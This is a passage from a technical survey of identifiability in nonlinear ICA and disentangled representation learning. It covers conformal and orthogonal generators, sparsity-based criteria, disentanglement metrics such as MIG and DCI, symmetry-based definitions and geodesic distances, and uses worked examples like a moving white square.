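Buchholz and colleagues proved that conformal generators with three or more factors are identifiable if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and each has a smooth, positive density on at least some interval. The data leave undetermined the factors' order, directions and shifts, and one scale common to all of them. A corollary allows a separate change of scale for each factor if the data could not also have come from a conformal generator with two or more Gaussian factors. These results also hold when the generator maps into a curved manifold in a high-dimensional space, so they cover the disc that moves and changes size.

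Suppose that g and g′ are conformal generators of the same images. The map h = g′⁻¹∘g from one set of factors to the other then preserves angles too. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem leaves very few such maps:

h(z) = b + α·A(z − a)/‖z − a‖^ε,

where A is a rotation or reflection, α is a number, and ε is 0 or 2. With ε = 0, h is a rigid motion with a change of scale. With ε = 2, it also contains an inversion, which exchanges points near a with points far away.

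Independence rules out the inversion. This is easiest to see when every factor has a bounded range, so the factors fill a box. An inversion bends each flat face into part of a sphere, unless the plane of that face passes through a. Opposite faces are parallel, so a can lie on only one plane of each pair, and at least three faces become curved. The new factors then don't fill a box, so they can't be independent. This leaves only rotations, which linear ICA handles.

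Simon and colleagues offer a shorter argument for uniform factors. Independence fixes volumes and conformality fixes angles, and a map that preserves both is a rigid motion. Other distributions still require the longer proof, because rescaling each factor separately to make it uniform generally destroys conformality.

With two factors, conformal maps are far more flexible. For example, one conformal map takes the inside of a square onto the inside of a disc, and a three-parameter family of them maps the square onto itself. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown that only a rotation remains undetermined if the learner knows where one point goes. Buchholz and colleagues removed that requirement for factors with bounded ranges whose densities stay between two positive numbers. The bounds on the density matter at the corners, because a conformal map that opens a corner of the square into a straight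 edge behaves like squaring a complex number. It compresses the area near the corner so strongly that the density there becomes infinite.

A learner can also replace independence with knowledge of the shape that the factors fill. Simon and colleagues show that, for conformal generators with three or more factors, this knowledge determines the factors up to the symmetries of that shape, unless an inversion maps the shape onto itself, as with a ball. In an experiment where the factors filled a crescent, they found exactly two solutions.

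### Why influences might be perpendicular

The example of the two separate discs requires a result for orthogonal generators. Gresele and colleagues proposed this class after the Darmois solutions had passed the first test they tried, and they call their approach independent mechanism analysis. It requires that the factors' influences on the observations not be tuned to one another. In the room with speakers and microphones, each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones. Nobody arranges the speakers' positions to suit one another, so their effects on the recording should be unrelated.

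To turn this into geometry, they imagine nature choosing the direction of each factor's influence at random. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of a 64 by 64 image, they typically lie within about one degree of a right angle. Independent mechanism analysis requires exact right angles, and measures departures from them by

c = Σ_i log ‖J_i‖ − ½ log det(JᵀJ),

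where J_i is column i of the Jacobian. This is the logarithm of the volume of a box with sides as long as the columns, minus the logarithm of the volume that the columns actually span. It is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately leaves it unchanged, which matches the ambiguities that no learner can remove.

The argument from random directions is weak for images, because the changes that factors produce are far from random. The horizontal and vertical positions of the tilted bar both affect the pixels along the same four edges. Under the bar's metric, the two influences are 127 degrees apart and c = 0.22, however fine the pixel grid. For the overlapping discs, moving one disc right and moving it up give c = 0.02, a much milder violation.

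The criterion does better at rejecting false solutions. Gresele and colleagues proved that the Darmois construction has a positive average c whenever at least two observed coordinates are dependent. They also proved that, when the true generator is conformal, the criterion rejects the rotation of Gaussian-transformed factors that Locatello and colleagues used, unless the rotation only swaps the non-Gaussian factors. For the white square, the mixed generator's columns are perpendicular when the square is at the centre of the frame, but more than 130 degrees apart when it is at (0.9, 0.5).

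They then learned Darmois solutions for 1,000 random two-factor generators, and all the solutions had clearly positive scores. Adding c as a penalty in training also brought the learned factors closer to the true ones. However, most of the generators in these experiments were conformal, and rejecting two well-known constructions doesn't rule out others.

### What local identifiability means

For orthogonal generators in general, Buchholz and colleagues proved only what they call local identifiability. Suppose a learner knows the generator at the start, and the generator then changes smoothly while staying orthogonal. If at every moment the learner sees unlabelled images and knows how the generator acts on factor values near the edge of their range, it can work out the generator everywhere. Equivalently, any smooth deformation of an orthogonal generator that leaves it unchanged near the edge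 must either change the distribution of images or break orthogonality. The radius-dependent rotations show that unrestricted generators can be deformed in this way without changing the distribution.

The idea of the proof is to write down equations for the velocity of the deformation. For the white square, let (X1, X2) be the velocity at which the new coordinates drift away from the true positions (z1, z2). Keeping the distribution uniform and the influences perpendicular requires, respectively,

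∂X1/∂z1 + ∂X2/∂z2 = 0,

∂X1/∂z2 + ∂X2/∂z1 = 0.

Differentiating the first equation by z1 and the second by z2, then subtracting, gives

∂²X1/∂z1² = ∂²X1/∂z2².

This is the equation of a vibrating string, with z1 as the position along the string and z2 as time. If the drift is zero near the edge, the string starts at rest with its ends held still, so it never moves. The same argument works for X2.

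Without knowledge of the edge, the two equations have a nonzero solution. The velocities X1 = sin(πz1)cos(πz2) and X2 = −cos(πz1)sin(πz2) satisfy both and keep every point inside the frame. For linear generators that stretch each factor by a random amount and then rotate, Buchholz and colleagues proved that, with probability one, no such deformation exists. Their proof doesn't cover the white square, which stretches both factors equally. They expect the result to hold there too, which would mean that the drift never grows into a real deformation, but they couldn't prove it.

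Local identifiability also does not rule out a completely different orthogonal generator that produces the same images but cannot be reached from the true one by smooth changes. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that no such generator exists in typical cases.

Volume-preserving generators are provably unidentifiable, partly because preserving volume imposes fewer equations than orthogonality or conformality does. With three factors, preserving volume places one equation on the Jacobian at each point, while orthogonality places three and conformality five. With three or more factors, a volume-preserving map can also send any finite list of distinct points to any other of the same length, so no finite number of labelled images could determine the map.

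### A round cloud with two sets of coordinates

Any full theorem for orthogonal generators has to deal with one counterexample. Let the centre of a moving disc follow a round Gaussian distribution. Its coordinates (x, y) are independent and perpendicular. Its distance R and angle φ from the middle of the cloud are also independent, because

(1/2π)·exp(−(x² + y²)/2) dx dy = (1/2π)·R·exp(−R²/2) dR dφ,

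and the right-hand side is a function of R times a constant. They are perpendicular too, as polar coordinates always are. So the same images have two orthogonal descriptions with independent factors, and each coordinate of one description depends on both coordinates of the other.

Polar coordinates are not isometric, so an isometry assumption would have left only the choice of axes open. Forbidding Gaussian factors does not help here, because neither R nor φ is Gaussian. The restriction has to apply to the distribution of the data. Gresele and colleagues note the example and conclude that their theorem about the Darmois construction needs its assumption of dependent observations. Buchholz and colleagues extend the example to every smooth, rotationally symmetric distribution in any number of dimensions.

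They don't regard it as a general obstacle. Round clouds are rare, and polar coordinates break down at R = 0, the end of their range. Every angle gives the same point there, so the map from (R, φ) to the disc's position has no inverse there.

### Conditions on pairs of models and on the edges

Simon and colleagues build such an exclusion into their assumptions and claim full identifiability for orthogonal generators. They treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor. The generator must also be real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Their two theorems assume four further conditions.

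- Orthogonality. The Jacobian is J = QD at every point, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and of unit length and the diagonal matrix D holds the strengths of the influences.
- A condition on pairs of models. Let f and g be two generators in the allowed class for the same images. At each image, the matrix R = Q_fᵀQ_g gives the rotation between their directions of influence. If, at some point, R doesn't change to any order when each factor varies alone, then it must not change to any order when several factors vary together.
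- A condition on the edge of the domain. After a rescaling that makes each factor uniform between 0 and 1, the generator must extend smoothly to the ends of these ranges, and every factor must still have an effect there. (This may hold only after a rotation of the factors, if the rotation preserves their distribution.)
- All combinations. The factors have bounded ranges, and any value of one can occur with any values of the others, so that after separate rescalings they fill a cube.

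Their Proposition 1 assumes the first three conditions, and also that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Proposition 2 replaces independence with the requirement that all combinations of factor values occur, and this requirement also guarantees good behaviour at the edges. According to both propositions, a learner can recover every factor up to reordering and a separate function applied to each.

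The condition on the edge excludes the polar coordinates, because the angle has no effect at R = 0. It also excludes the (x, y) description of the Gaussian cloud, because the positions go to infinity at the ends of the uniform range. It excludes every linear generator with unbounded factors. Simon and colleagues present Proposition 1 as a nonlinear generalisation of linear ICA, but it doesn't cover linear ICA with unbounded sources, such as those that follow a Laplace distribution.

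Whether all combinations of factors occur depends on the dataset. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated but separable, since a heated room can stand on a high mountain. The earlier example of a ball on a field shows how this requirement can rule out one set of coordinates and not another, without assuming independence. On a rectangular field, the ball can reach the greatest distance from the centre only in the directions of the corners, so distance and angle fail and (x, y) pass. On a circular field, (x, y) fail because the ball can't be at the far right and the far top at once. Distance and angle allow all combinations there, but the angle is undefined at the centre, so neither description satisfies the theorem. The disc that moves and changes size also fails if it must stay inside the frame, because a large disc has less room to move than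 a small one and some combinations of position and size are missing.

### How much the condition on pairs carries

The proof compares two models on the closed cube. Any map between them that satisfies the assumptions sends faces of the cube to faces and edges to edges. On each face, the perpendicular direction must match a single factor of the other model. Several faces meet along each edge, so R must be a fixed reordering of the factors there, apart from signs. At a corner, R therefore doesn't change when any one factor varies alone. The condition on pairs then implies that R is constant near the corner, and because R is analytic, it is constant throughout the cube.

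So orthogonality and the cube determine R only along the edges, and the condition on pairs extends the result to the interior. An example shows that nothing else in Proposition 2 would do so. For the white square, with both positions between 0 and 1, define

u1 = z1 + 0.1·sin(πz1)·cos(πz2).

u1 can be pictured as the elevation of a hillside above the frame. It is 0 along the left side, 1 along the right side, and always rises from left to right. Lines of steepest ascent cross the contour lines at right angles. The top and bottom of the frame are lines of steepest ascent, so every such line runs from the left side to the right side. We define u2 as the vertical position at which a line starts on the left side.

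The coordinates u1 and u2 are smooth and change the image in perpendicular directions. Every elevation occurs on every line, so all combinations of u1 and u2 occur. But each coordinate mixes horizontal and vertical position. When the square moves straight up from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.75), u1 falls from 0.57 to 0.43, and at the centre of the frame the new directions are 17 degrees away from horizontal and vertical. Other hillsides give infinitely many more examples, and only the condition on pairs excludes them.

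The condition on pairs does not determine which description is the true one. It fails for the straight and bent coordinates as a pair, so an allowed class can contain either one but not both. A class containing only the bent coordinates, with their reorderings and rescalings, would satisfy every assumption. Given the other assumptions of Proposition 2, two models meet the condition exactly when they differ harmlessly, so the condition is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion.

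Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would be a mechanism that belongs to none of them. They describe all of Assumption 1, which combines orthogonality with the condition on pairs, as a criterion for what a representation should be, not a property to verify in data. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that orthogonality alone determines the factors.

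Requiring independence narrows the choice. If z1 and z2 are uniform and independent, u1 and u2 are nearly but not exactly independent, because u1 bends in the same way as the vibrating string. With suitable labels for the lines, replacing 0.1 by a smaller number reduces the departure from independence in proportion to the square of that number. A learner would find it hard to detect a slight bend from a finite sample. Buchholz and colleagues essentially conjecture that, apart from the exceptional cases, orthogonality and exact independence suffice without the condition on pairs.

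### Experiments with 720 flows

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that assign an exact probability density to each observation. They varied the number of factors (3, 6 or 9), whether the factors were independent or dependent, whether the generator was conformal or only orthogonal, and whether training included the penalty c. They repeated each of the 24 settings 30 times. Each dataset had 10,000 observations, with as many dimensions as there were factors.

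They drew the dependent factors from a random, untrained flow and mixed in a uniform distribution, usually with a weight of a quarter, so that every combination could occur. To build the generators that were only orthogonal, they took groups of three factors, applied maps such as polar or elliptic coordinates to two factors in each group, rotated the result into a solid, and added conformal maps within and across groups.

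The flows without the penalty fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was much better, often nearly perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. Scores fell with nine factors, which Simon and colleagues attribute to optimisation because some flows converged to solutions in which the learned range folded onto itself. To counter this, they added a loss that penalises a flow for sending points near the boundary outside the expected range, which requires some prior knowledge of that range. They also report that removing a similar pressure towards orthogonality from variational autoencoders lowered the models' scores.

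The comparison between flows with and without the penalty is strong evidence that orthogonality helps. The results for dependent factors are harder to interpret, because nothing in the training enforced the condition on pairs. When the generator is conformal, bending two of the factors as in the hillside example keeps the penalty at exactly zero. A sufficiently flexible model of the factors' distribution would then fit the data equally well, so the flows could have learned the bent factors instead of the true ones. Perhaps they avoided this because the networks have an inductive bias toward simpler solutions, which would not be a consequence of the theorem.

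Mildly bent coordinates can also score high. For uniformly distributed positions, u1 has a correlation of about 0.98 with the true horizontal position. The other reported score, the nonlinear Amari distance, is more sensitive to such errors because it compares Jacobians and is zero only for perfect separation.

The penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step. Simon and colleagues say this makes the method too computationally demanding for images, and that enforcing orthogonality efficiently there is still an open problem.

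### Criteria that ignore the distribution

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors only by how they act on the observations and allow almost any distribution over them. They point out that perpendicular influences aren't enough to identify the factors in this setting, since even local isometries leave the axes undetermined without statistical assumptions.

Perpendicularity is a condition on a sum over pixels, in which positive and negative terms can cancel. When a disc moves right or up, it changes nearly all the same pixels along its outline, and the products cancel only in total. Matthes and colleagues replace the sum with four conditions on individual pixels or higher derivatives:

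- Disjointness: no pixel responds to two factors.
- Mutual non-inclusion: two factors may affect some of the same pixels, but neither affects all the pixels that the other does.
- A sparsity gap: the Jacobian has fewer nonzero entries in the true factors than in any coordinates that mix them.
- Higher-order separability: the mixed derivatives of some order n across two factors are zero. For n = 2, the image is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor.

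Disjointness implies the other three. For each criterion, they prove that a learner whose own model satisfies it recovers the factors up to order and an invertible function of each, provided that no factor splits further under the same criterion. The proofs for mutual non-inclusion and higher-order separability need additional conditions. The results hold near each point, and they extend to the whole domain if, for instance, the domain has no holes and stays connected when any one factor is held constant. A factor may also be a block of several coordinates, such as everything about one object.

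The white square has a sparsity gap. Moving it sideways changes the pixels along two edges, and moving it up changes those along the other two. In tilted coordinates, at least one movement changes all four edges. A learner that looks for the sparsest Jacobian would therefore find the horizontal and vertical positions, even if they followed an isotropic Gaussian distribution, from which linear ICA could not recover them. A disc has no such gap, because moving it in any direction changes nearly its whole outline.

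If the square stands on one corner, the sparsity gap favours the diagonal positions, because moving it diagonally changes only two edges. When the horizontal and vertical positions vary independently and uniformly, local isometry with ICA returns those positions, while the sparsity criterion returns the diagonals. The results differ because sparsity depends on the object's shape and independence depends on how its positions were chosen.

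For the overlapping discs, where orthogonality fails, sparsity may at least separate one disc from the other. The visible outlines meet at only two points, so few pixels respond to both discs. In photographs, however, Matthes and colleagues expect disjointness to fail wherever there are shadows, reflections, transparency or partial occlusion. Mutual non-inclusion allows these but fails, for example, when an object is visible only through its reflection. For single-coordinate factors, the sparsity gap can fail only if they share more than half of the pixels they affect.

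Minimising the number of nonzero entries directly is intractable, so Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a penalty that is zero when no output responds to two factors. They used synthetic data with two, three or five blocks of Gaussian factors and varied how many outputs responded to more than one block. The penalty worked reliably when this overlap was small, but training ended in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

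## The case that only a class of equivalent descriptions can be recovered

Local isometry, orthogonality and sparsity are different ways to single out one set of factors, up to order and scale. Proponents of the third position reject that goal. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that trying to recover the true factors requires assuming that latent variables are objectively real and that the model class contains the process that generated the data. They propose judging a model by its intended use instead.

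In this framework, a task is any calculation that uses a model's latent coordinates. A task is identifiable if all models that fit the data equally well give the same result. Suppose laboratory A's model uses the white square's true position as its latent coordinates, and laboratory B's model uses the completely mixed coordinates from the impossibility theorem. If each generates the image at the latent point (0.9, 0.5), A's image has the square at (0.9, 0.5) and B's has it at (0.82, 0.18). This task is not identifiable, because the pair of numbers has meaning only within a particular model. If both laboratories instead take the same two images and measure the shortest path between them along the image manifold, their results agree.

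Definitions of disentanglement similarly differ in which reparameterisations count as harmless, and a learner has to recover the factors only up to those.

### One coordinate per factor

The usual definition lets a learner reorder the factors and apply a separate invertible function to each. A rotation breaks it, unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. Many published scores rest on this definition, but they react to a rotation very differently. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the main ones:

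- The mutual information gap (MIG) takes each factor, finds the two learned coordinates that carry most information about it, and divides the difference between them by the factor's entropy.
- DCI disentanglement (the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a predictor for each factor and records how much it relies on each coordinate. The score is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor.
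- Separated attribute predictability (SAP) is the gap in accuracy between the two coordinates that best predict a factor on their own.
- Modularity compares a coordinate's information about its main factor with its information about the others.
- The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed while the others vary, and test whether a simple classifier can tell from the coordinates which factor it was.

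For two independent, uniform factors rotated by an angle θ, these definitions give a SAP of cos 2θ with linear regression and a MIG of about ln(cot θ)/ln 20 with the usual 20 bins. The table ignores small binning errors and, for DCI, uses the absolute weights of a linear predictor to measure reliance. An unrotated model scores 1 on every row.

| Score | 10° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
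| MCC | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Modularity | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| SAP | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MIG | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0 |

The FactorVAE classifier predicts which factor was fixed from the coordinate that varies least. When z1 is fixed, the spreads of the two learned coordinates are in the ratio sin θ to cos θ, so the first coordinate varies less at every angle below 45 degrees and the classifier is always correct. A model can therefore score 1 while its axes are 40 degrees off. At 45 degrees the two spreads are equal, so the classifier does no better than chance.

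Even small rotations lower MIG and DCI scores. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced MIG, reports low scores even when only two variables are not aligned with the axes. MIG is also 0 for a model whose coordinates contain no information about the factors, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether a model has rotated the factors or lost them.

MIG also misses a failure that DCI disentanglement detects. As *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains, a model can get a high MIG by storing each factor in a single coordinate, even if that coordinate stores several factors. For example, a learner could encode two factors with four possible values each by returning 4·z1 + z2 as its first coordinate and noise as its second. Its MIG would be 1, because the first coordinate determines both factors and the second determines neither,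 but its DCI disentanglement would be 0.

These differences still matter because papers such as *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) continue to report MIG, DCI and SAP together as standard measures. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled. Part of the disagreement comes from how the scores are estimated, and part arises because the metrics penalize different changes to a representation.

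Sometimes a learned representation fails to match a recorded factor because the images do not determine that factor. Some benchmark datasets contain ovals at every angle, and an oval looks the same after a 180-degree turn. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* notes that a learner gives both angles the same value, so no representation computed from the images could match the recorded angle.

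### One block of coordinates per factor

A definition that allows blocks suits factors that do not fit on a line, such as an object's orientation in space. Matthes and colleagues call a learned generator g′ disentangled relative to the true generator g if g = g′∘h, where h computes each learned block from a single true factor. The learner may reorder the blocks and apply any invertible map inside a block. If one learned block may contain several true factors, they call the result partial disentanglement.

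A rotation that mixes the white square's horizontal and vertical positions breaks the one-coordinate definition, but it is allowed here if position counts as one factor with two coordinates. The same is true of the radius-dependent rotations. The earlier rotation whose angle grows with the square's brightness is still forbidden, because it would make the learned position block depend on brightness.

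The weakness is that someone has to decide how large the blocks are. If position and brightness form a single block, every invertible representation passes and there is nothing to learn. Matthes and colleagues deal with this by requiring that no factor can be split further under whichever of their pixel-level criteria is used.

### Symmetry-based disentanglement

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define factors by the transformations that can act on a scene. Their example is an object on a grid that can move one step in any of four directions or take one step around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the opposite side, so every series of steps can continue and every step can be undone. The transformations form a group G, which is a product of three smaller groups:

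G = Gx × Gy × Gc,

for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Moves from different groups can take place in either order with the same result.

Let f be the map from scenes to codes. The representation is disentangled relative to this decomposition if it meets two conditions.

1. Every transformation g of the scene has a counterpart that acts on the codes, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every scene w.
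2. The space of codes splits into three subspaces, and each of the three groups changes only its own subspace.

The subspaces can have any number of dimensions and need not follow the axes of the code. If a learner returns (0.87·z1 − 0.5·z2, 0.5·z1 + 0.87·z2), horizontal moves shift the code along the direction (0.87, 0.5) and vertical moves shift it along (−0.5, 0.87). Those two lines are the subspaces, so a rotated code still satisfies the definition, and so does a code transformed by any other invertible linear map. A code rotated by an angle that depends on the radius does not, because no fixed straight line contains the effect of horizontal moves. But that code does satisfy the definition if the chosen decomposition treats all movement as one group, because position is then a single two-dimensional subspace.

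Higgins and colleagues apply the definition to 3D rotation and conclude that orientation belongs in a single subspace, rather than in separate coordinates for rotation about the x, y and z axes. Turning an object by 90 degrees about x and then y gives a different result from turning it about y and then x, so the group of rotations is not a product of the three single-axis rotation groups.

The definition depends on a decomposition the user must supply. Suppose the grid has as many horizontal positions as there are colours, and let x be the horizontal position and c the colour. The moves "one step right" and "one step right with a change of colour" also split the group into two independent parts. Relative to that decomposition, the code (x − c, c) is disentangled, because the first move changes only x − c and the second changes only c. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may decompose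 in ways that mix position and colour. They call some decompositions natural, leave finding them to later work, and expect agents to discover them by acting in the world, much as gravity distinguishes vertical movement from horizontal.

(They also state that a cycle splits into smaller cycles whenever its number of steps is not prime, and give four as an example. A cycle of four steps in fact can't be split this way. A cycle of six can, into cycles of two and three.)

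A stricter version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) formalizes, requires each transformation to act on its subspace as a matrix. A position that wraps around after N steps then needs two numbers, cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N), and one step rotates this pair by 2π/N. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that two dimensions are not enough for an object with two such positions, and build a representation with four. This representation scores about 0 on MIG, however, because the cosine and the sine carry equal information about the position.

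Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot determine from still images how the transformations act. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue. In one world the colour action takes it from red to green to blue and back to red, and in another it takes it from red to blue to green and back to red. The two worlds produce the same photographs, so the learner needs transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

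In their experiment, a variational autoencoder trained on still images recovered an object's two positions, up to scale, but did not capture the wrap-around at the edges. A second network learned that from transitions. They then trained a different autoencoder on transitions, with a learned matrix for each action, and it found the four-dimensional linear representation. An ordinary autoencoder with four dimensions had used only two.

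The theorem does not consider similarity between images. Red, green and blue are about equally different, but on a wheel of thirty finely graded hues, each hue looks most like its two neighbours. A learner that measured distances between images could probably recover the order of the hues from photographs, though not the direction in which the action moves through them. Transitions are also limited because, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out, not every action is a symmetry. Eating an item, for example, may be impossible to undo.

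### Linear identifiability

A learner can also aim to recover the factors only up to an affine map, so that rotations and skewed mixtures don't count as errors. Hessian eigenmaps gives this result before the ICA step. Khemakhem and colleagues reach a similar stage in their theorem on data with an extra observation u, where the learned summaries of the factors are a linear function of the true ones. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this stage depends only on the exponential-family form of the factor distributions, not on a smooth generator or independent factors.

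Affine maps keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, which is enough for some tasks. If an affine map relates two sets of coordinates, a linear classifier can make the same predictions from either. Analogies that complete a parallelogram, where the answer to "a is to b as c is to what?" is the code b + c − a, also have the same answer in both. But affine maps can change lengths and angles, so two laboratories using different coordinates may disagree about which of two images is closer to a third.

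### Distances only

Syrota and colleagues aim to identify the distances between points instead of their coordinates. In their example, two training runs of the same model on gene activity data from many cells found similar clusters but arranged them differently, so the straight-line distances between clusters changed. In their experience, experts care about relationships between points and rarely attach meaning to the coordinates.

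They measure latent distances with the induced metric, which makes a path as long as the curve of images it generates. Suppose g and g′ generate the same image manifold. The map g′⁻¹∘g turns any path in the first latent space into a path in the second that generates the same images, so the two paths have the same length. The geodesic distance between two images, which is the length of the shortest path between them, is therefore the same in every such model. By the same argument, angles, volumes and curvature are also identifiable.

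Moving the white square from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) and then to (0.9, 0.9) covers a distance of 0.4 each time. In laboratory B's entangled coordinates, the straight-line lengths of these moves are 0.45 and 0.35. If B measures with the induced metric instead, it also gets two equal distances.

Syrota and colleagues assume that the generators are smooth and injective, that the columns of the Jacobian are always linearly independent, and that all the models describe the same manifold. They also prove that straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the manifold is flat. Anyone who wants to compare codes by straight-line distance therefore has to assume flatness, as the isometry methods do.

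To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between 100 fixed pairs of test images in each. Geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances in both experiments, one on handwritten digits and the other on photographs of faces. They made this the null hypothesis of their test, so their p-values of 1.00 show only that the data do not contradict it. The t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces are better evidence, because a test in the usual direction would give p-values near zero.

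A distance can be identifiable and still be almost useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 1 between any two different points. Their own distances depend on how the user chooses to measure the difference between two nearby observations. They argue that most data come with units, which makes this choice easier. That is convincing for physical measurements but less so for pixels.

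| Definition | What the learner must recover | Harmless changes | Does a rotation of the factors break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per factor | Each factor in its own coordinate | Reordering, and a separate function of each factor | Yes, except by multiples of 90° |
| One block per factor | Each factor in its own block | Reordering, and any invertible map inside a block | Only if it mixes blocks |
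| Symmetry-based | A subspace for each given group of transformations | Invertible linear maps, and changes inside a subspace | No |
| Linear identifiability | The factors up to an affine map | All affine maps | No |
| Distances only | Lengths and angles on the manifold | All smooth invertible maps | No |

### Splitting a manifold by its metric

Distances may reveal some factors without providing coordinates for them. *Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (2021) defines disentanglement by treating the data manifold as a product of smaller manifolds, one for each factor, where the squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared distances within each. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020), Pfau, Higgins and colleagues show when a learner can find such a product from the metric.

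Their method relies on how an arrow's direction can change when it travels around a loop without being turned along the way. For example, an arrow starts at the north pole of a globe, pointing along a meridian. It moves down to the equator, a quarter of the way around, and back up to the pole, where it points 90 degrees away from its original direction. On a flat sheet, an arrow always returns unchanged. Mathematicians call the set of all rotations that loops can produce the holonomy group.

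In a product of two globes, an arrow tangent to the first globe stays tangent to it when carried around any loop. De Rham proved the converse in 1952. If the directions at a point divide into perpendicular sets that no loop mixes, the manifold is a product near that point. The whole manifold is a product if, in addition, every loop on it can shrink to a point and no shortest path runs into an edge.

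On a flat manifold, carrying an arrow around a small loop never turns it, so every division into perpendicular directions passes the test. A plane is the product of a horizontal and a vertical line, but also of two lines at 30 and 120 degrees, or of any other perpendicular pair. This follows directly from the theorem, though Pfau and colleagues do not spell it out, and it is why they require each factor to have a nontrivial holonomy group. They contrast their main example, rotation in three dimensions, with movement in a plane, where holonomy is trivial.

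This is awkward for the one-coordinate definition, because a factor with a single coordinate is a line or a circle, which is always flat, and a product of flat factors is flat. So if every factor has one coordinate and distances split as a product, the local metric can't separate the factors. For example, isometry recovers the parameters of the white square and the moving disc best, up to a rigid motion, but the metric does not determine the axes. This is why Theorem 1 of Horan and colleagues requires independent, non-Gaussian factors.

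The extent of a flat manifold can single out one pair of axes. A region of the plane is a product of two intervals only if it is a rectangle, and the intervals must then lie along its sides. But this relies on which positions occur, the same information linear ICA gets from the edges of a cloud of points. The axes can also be identified in a world where both directions wrap around after the same distance, because its shortest closed loops run along them.

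The two separate discs from the discussion of orthogonal generators show a mixed case. Disc A only moves, so its part of the metric is flat. Disc B also changes its radius r, which makes its part curved. The curvature is 1/(4πr³), as before, in planes that contain the size direction and −1/(8πr³) in the plane of the two positions. Since neither value is zero, small loops turn every direction of B's factors towards every other. The metric therefore separates the two discs but doesn't separate B's size from its position or determine axes for A. A learner would get one block per object rather than the full list of factors a person would write down.

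Pfau and colleagues call their algorithm the Geometric Manifold Component Estimator, or GEOMANCER. It works from a sample of points in four steps.

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, and use PCA on each neighbourhood to find the tangent directions, as Hessian eigenmaps does.
2. For each link, find the rotation that best lines up the two sets of tangent directions. This approximates carrying an arrow from one point to the next.
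3. Assign a symmetric matrix to each point so that the matrices change as little as possible along the links. The projection onto the directions of one factor gives such an assignment, so these solutions reveal the factors.
4. Find the directions that these matrices share, and group them by factor.

The algorithm found the right factors of artificial products of up to five spheres and rotation groups, but only when the number of data points was above a threshold. The largest runs used a million points and took days.

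They then rendered 100,000 images each of two 3D models, a bunny and a dragon, in random orientations and with light from random directions. The two factors are the orientation and the light direction, and both have nontrivial holonomy. The score is the average angle between the true tangent directions of each factor and the ones that GEOMANCER found. Guessing gives about 72 degrees. The results for the bunny, in degrees, were:

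| Input to GEOMANCER | Average error |
|---|---|
| True factors | 1.4 |
| True factors after a rotation | 1.4 |
| True factors with each coordinate rescaled at random | 41 |
| True factors after a random linear map | 81 |
| Coordinates from Laplacian eigenmaps, using the true nearest neighbours | 21 |
| Pixels | 72 |
| Codes of a variational autoencoder | 74 |

The method is unaffected by rotations, as it should be, but it fails after a general linear map. Linear identifiability is therefore not enough to split the factors this way. Geodesic distances would be enough in principle, because Syrota and colleagues prove that every model of the same manifold gives the same parallel transport, the rule for moving tangent vectors along paths. Any product structure in the chosen metric is then identifiable too.

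The failure on pixels shows how much the method depends on that metric. Pfau and colleagues conclude that they have reduced unsupervised disentangling to learning the right distances without supervision, which they leave as an open problem. The method separated the true factors without labels, but those factors came with a metric under which the space of orientations and light directions was already a product.

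### What the data leave undetermined

Xi and Bloem-Reddy write their result on the remaining ambiguity in terms of two sets. For the class F of generators that a learner allows, A(F) contains every map g′⁻¹∘g between two of them. For the class P of factor distributions, A(P) contains every invertible map that turns one of them into another. The data leave undetermined the maps in

A(F) ∩ A(P).

For a distribution fixed in advance, A(P) is the group of measure-preserving maps, and none of them can be ruled out if the generators are unrestricted. For the uniform square, this group contains the eight symmetries of the square, the radius-dependent rotations, and the complete mixing maps. On the third position, a property is real only if every map in the group leaves it unchanged.

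Equivalent descriptions are not always related by a group of measure-preserving maps, because some of the maps change the distribution if the learner does not fix it. In linear ICA, for example, rescaling a factor changes its variance, but the new distribution is also allowed, so the scale remains undetermined. By contrast, a linear model with a fixed, round Gaussian determines the scale but not the rotation.

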